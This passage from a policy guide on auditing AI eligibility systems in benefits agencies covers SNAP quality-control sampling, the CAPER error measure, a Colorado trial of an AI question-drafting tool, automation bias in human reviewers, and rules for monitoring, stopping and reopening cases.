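A margin of two points would need 457 cases, since doubling the margin cuts the sample to a quarter. The agency needs a full sample for each group whose rate it wants to measure, so 1,825 decisions of all kinds would not give the same precision for denials.

Even if a random sample of denials contains no errors, some of the other denials may be wrong. If 1% of all denials were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of cases in an error-free sample gives roughly the highest error rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence. That rate is about 1% for 300 cases and 5% for 60.

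### How SNAP measures payment errors

SNAP has sampled cases this way for decades, and its quality control system is the closest existing precedent for an agency that uses AI. Every month, each state draws one sample of households that received benefits and another of decisions to deny, suspend or end them. A large state must normally review at least 2,400 paid cases and 800 denials or terminations a year. It can choose 1,020 and 680 instead if it agrees not to challenge its error rates because of the smaller samples.

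Under eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, reviewers of paid cases read the file, interview the household (normally in person), and seek confirmation from sources such as banks and payroll records when the household's own documents are inadequate. They can therefore discover unreported income that neither a caseworker nor a language model could find in the file.

The payment error rate is the total dollars the state overpaid and underpaid, divided by the total benefits. Overpayments and underpayments don't cancel out, so overpaying one household by $100 and underpaying another by $100 counts as $200 of error. Small errors don't count, and the cutoff for fiscal year 2024 was $56 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). If a household was not eligible, its entire benefit counts as an error.

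The 10.62% national rate for fiscal year 2025 amounts to $10.1 billion, according to USDA. The rate measures dollars, not the share of households that got a wrong decision, so an agency can't compare it with a model's share of wrong decisions.

States do the initial reviews, and federal staff then re-examine some of the same cases to set the official rate. This outside check matters because a state that pays for a high error rate has a reason to find fewer errors. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2023*, the department published no national payment error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016, after reviews of the integrity of quality control systems across the country. An agency that lets the vendor or the project team grade its own system runs the same risk of undercounting errors.

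An auditor of a new system would be unwise to copy some of the exclusions. The sample of paid cases leaves out households that keep their benefits while they appeal, and the sample of denials leaves out cases that closed because the certification period ran out. The auditor should review such cases separately, since the system's mistakes are likely to turn up in disputes and lapsed renewals.

### What the 44% figure covers

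SNAP measures errors in denials, suspensions and terminations with the case and procedural error rate (CAPER). People often cite it as evidence that 44% of SNAP denials are wrong. For example, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) says that 44% of denials "are incorrect" and cites USDA's page on the measure.

That page, USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, shows that the figure covers much more than wrong decisions. In fiscal year 2023 the rate was 44.5%, and a case counted as an error if it had any of several faults:

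| What reviewers checked | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The decision | 17% inaccurate, 2% "insufficient" |
| The content of the notice | 18% inaccurate, 15% unclear or not specific, 4% missing required language |
| The timing of the action | 13% late, 3% early |
| The timing of the notice | 7% never sent, 4% late |

The 44.5% includes households that were clearly over the income limit but received a confusing letter. Unclear letters do harm people, as the Tennessee ruling shows, but that harm is different from refusing food assistance to someone who qualifies. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) notes that the measure has included these procedural requirements only since fiscal year 2012, so comparing the 44.5% with rates from before then would also be misleading.

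The 17% is not quite the share of denials that turned away eligible people. Under eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases*, a denial is invalid if the reviewer can't verify the specific reason in the notice. If the heating grant followed this rule, denying the version of Maria with $12,000 in savings in a letter that cited a missing certificate would count as an error even though she doesn't qualify, so 17% may be too high in that respect.

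It may be too low in another respect, because reviewers of denials work mainly from the file and contact the household only in some cases, so they can miss facts that nobody asked about. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker to complete the interview, the state can deny the application for a missed interview and record the denial as proper. Such denials may be common. CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes a study of about a decade of one state's records, in which 35% of new applications were denied for procedural reasons. The records don't show how many of those applicants would have qualified.

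FRAC misreads CAPER when it writes that states with rates above 50% have wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. That counts faulty notices as wrong decisions. It also uses the wrong denominator, since CAPER covers only households that the state denied or cut off and leaves out the eligible people it approved. In the heating grant example, this mistake would turn 2.5% into 10%.

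The rate has fallen since. *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) gives 38.34% for fiscal year 2025, and 36.38% for the following October to March according to the states' own reviews. In fiscal year 2025, state rates ranged from 6.19% in South Dakota to 75.23% in Georgia. Notices could explain part of that gap, because one badly written template can put a fault in every letter that uses it. An agency can avoid this confusion by publishing separate figures for wrong decisions, wrong reasons and late letters.

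### Comparing the system with caseworkers

The agency's current process also makes mistakes, as Amsterdam's did. If caseworkers wrongly deny more people than the system does, rejecting the system for its 3% error rate would leave applicants worse off.

The fairest comparison gives caseworkers and the model the same applications. Suppose that out of 500 decisions, caseworkers get 40 wrong and the model gets 30 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. Then only the caseworkers are wrong in 25 cases, and only the model is wrong in 15. By the test used earlier for changed names, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The model may be better, but 500 cases are too few to be confident. The auditor should also compare false denials separately, because a system could make fewer errors in total and still refuse more eligible people.

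Magesh and colleagues ran one of the few randomized trials of a language model inside a benefits agency. They worked with Colorado's labor department on unemployment insurance, which generally covers people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. When a worker and an employer give different accounts, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions before deciding. The researchers trained two small models based on Meta's Llama 3. One suggested topics to ask about and the other drafted the questions, but neither decided eligibility.

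Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. Each adjudicator alternated weekly between working with the tool and without it. One was promoted partway through and left some claims unfinished, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800. Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared drafts for the same claim side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons, including some with drafts by the model alone and some with the questions the agency had originally sent.

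| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per draft, with and without the tool | 4 seconds less with the tool (p = 0.8) |
| Quality, with and without the tool | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Questions per follow-up | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without |
| Model alone against the original questions | Model preferred 54% of the time, original 31% |
| Unaided adjudicators against the original questions | Adjudicators preferred 56% of the time, original 26% |

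The tool brought no measurable gain in speed or quality, although all eight adjudicators called it useful. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones, editing took up the time the adjudicators had saved. With only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The model looked much better than the agency's past work. That result comes from only 90 comparisons and has a p-value of 0.1, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's claim that the model "significantly outperformed" the old questions. But the unaided adjudicators in the trial also beat the old questions by a similar amount. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, benefited from having no backlog and a clearer screen, or taken more care because they were in a study.

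An agency comparing the model only with its old files would have credited the model with an improvement that people also achieved without it. The comparison group has to work at the same time, on the same cases and in the same conditions as the people who have the model. Those conditions should also resemble an ordinary week. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model would probably help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff, but they did not test it during one. They also judge that it performed about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, although reviewers who compared the two directly preferred the adjudicators' drafts.

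Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', so the tool may have helped weaker drafters and made the work more consistent. However, this finding rests on two people singled out by their survey answers.

The trial provides no evidence about eligibility decisions made by language models. The researchers did not measure whether better questions led to more accurate decisions or fewer appeals, and they left appeals to future work. An agency considering a model that decides eligibility could reuse the design, using the answer key instead of the reviewers' preferences.

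### Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Having a person make the final decision protects applicants only if that person notices when the system is wrong. Agencies often cite this safeguard in response to concerns about errors, but reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with newer AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

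Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

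Training people about AI may not be enough to keep them from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, according to the trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians diagnosed six invented patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the patients. This group scored significantly lower than the other.

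*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect. Medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice fixed a mistake in another 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the experts accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger. The effect may have been milder because the experts had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's estimate.

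*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Trained caseworkers may therefore be less prone to this bias, but an agency has to test its own staff rather than rely on a figure from medicine or an online experiment.

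In Colorado, adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits generally improved it. Magesh and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the adjudicators were not over-relying on the tool. But the researchers planted no errors to test whether adjudicators would catch them, and rewording a question is easier than rejecting a confident recommendation to deny someone.

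To test reviewers directly, the auditor mixes cases with known mistakes into their ordinary work. One recommendation might deny Maria because of her daughter's income, and another might approve someone whose savings are too high. The cases should be invented or already closed, and the software must block any letters about them. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. Planted errors should be fairly rare, because reviewers may become more suspicious than usual if three in ten recommendations are wrong, as in much of the mammogram experiment.

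If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, with a plausible range from about 63% to 84%. If the system gets 4% of decisions wrong, about 1% of decisions would still be wrong after review, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The auditor also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, since those changes add new errors.

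Plans for AI tools often assume the share of flagged errors that reviewers will correct. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which a language model flags possible mistakes in SNAP cases and staff check them before the state pays. Under the main assumptions, reviewing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. If staff checked every flag, the state would then correct 64% of the visible errors. That share would drop to 36% if reviewers corrected only 45% of the real errors they checked.

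The advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood calls the ability of generative AI to find these errors "largely unproven". The data also cover only households that received benefits, so the simulation can't show whether the extra checks would lead to more wrongful denials.

### What to monitor after launch

A good result before launch applies only to the system the auditor tested. The agency's contract should lock the model version, because a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. For every decision, the agency should store the letter, the extracted facts, the output, and the versions of the model, instructions and rules.

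Whenever any of those versions changes, even by a sentence in the instructions, the agency reruns the whole test set before using the new version. Rerunning the tests can't detect a change in the letters, though. A new application form or a cold winter that brings in many first-time applicants could raise the error rate while every test still passes.

For that reason, the agency also has to keep sampling real denials. SNAP draws about a twelfth of its annual sample each month, which would reveal a problem in March sooner than a single review in December. Monthly samples are small, so the agency should look at the running total as well as the latest month.

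Appeals take less work to track and can point to specific faults. Ten appeals in a month about relatives' incomes would be a good reason to check how the model reads those incomes. But most people never appeal. If 20 of the 200 people wrongly denied in the example appealed and won, the agency would see 20 reversals in 2,000 denials and might report an error rate of 1% instead of 10%. Misleading letters, like the one that cited only Maria's income, reduce appeals further. A fall in appeals could therefore mean either better decisions or less informative letters.

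### When to stop the system and reopen cases

The agency should decide before launch what error rate would make it stop using the system, who has the authority to stop it, and how staff would handle applications in the meantime. If it waits until after a bad result, the people responsible for the project will have an incentive to dismiss the result as a fluke.

SNAP has such a threshold, which is useful because everyone knows it in advance. A state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must submit a plan to correct the causes, on top of any share of benefit costs it has to pay. But FRAC points out that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. States with a CAPER above the national average also need a corrective plan, although that rate does not determine their share of benefit costs. An agency that limits only false approvals would similarly encourage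 its staff to make the model stricter, so it needs a separate limit for false denials.

A threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose the heating grant agency expects 2% of its denials to be wrong, reviews 200 random denials a month, and stops the system if 10 or more are wrong:

| True share of denials that are wrong | Chance of stopping in a given month |
|---|---|
| 2% | Under 1% |
| 5% | About 55% |
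| 8% | About 96% |

This rule rarely stops a system that performs as expected and almost always catches a rate of 8% within a month. A rate of 5% could go unnoticed for a month or two, but the chance of catching it within three months is about 91%. An agency that considers 5% unacceptable could review more denials or stop at a lower count, which would cause more false alarms.

When a fault repeats, the decision to stop automated denials should not depend on the error rate. If the auditor confirms that the system always denies people who qualify through the income route when their savings are high, one example is enough to stop automated denials of that kind, even if few people have been affected so far.

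Stopping the system protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already refused. When a SNAP review finds a wrongful denial, the reviewer reports it so that the state can correct that household's case and restore lost benefits. A software fault probably affected other people too, so the agency has to look for them. If it knows the cause, it can correct the system, rerun the stored letters received since the fault began, and send every case with a different result to a caseworker. If it can't find the cause, staff should review all denials issued since the last sample that met the limit.

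The plan should set a deadline for this work, because an agency can know about a fault for years without fixing it, as TennCare did. The agency should also reopen cases without waiting for applicants to reply to a letter, since some will have moved or given up. In a case like Maria's, the agency already has the letter that proves she qualified, so it can correct the decision and pay what it owes without asking her to apply again.
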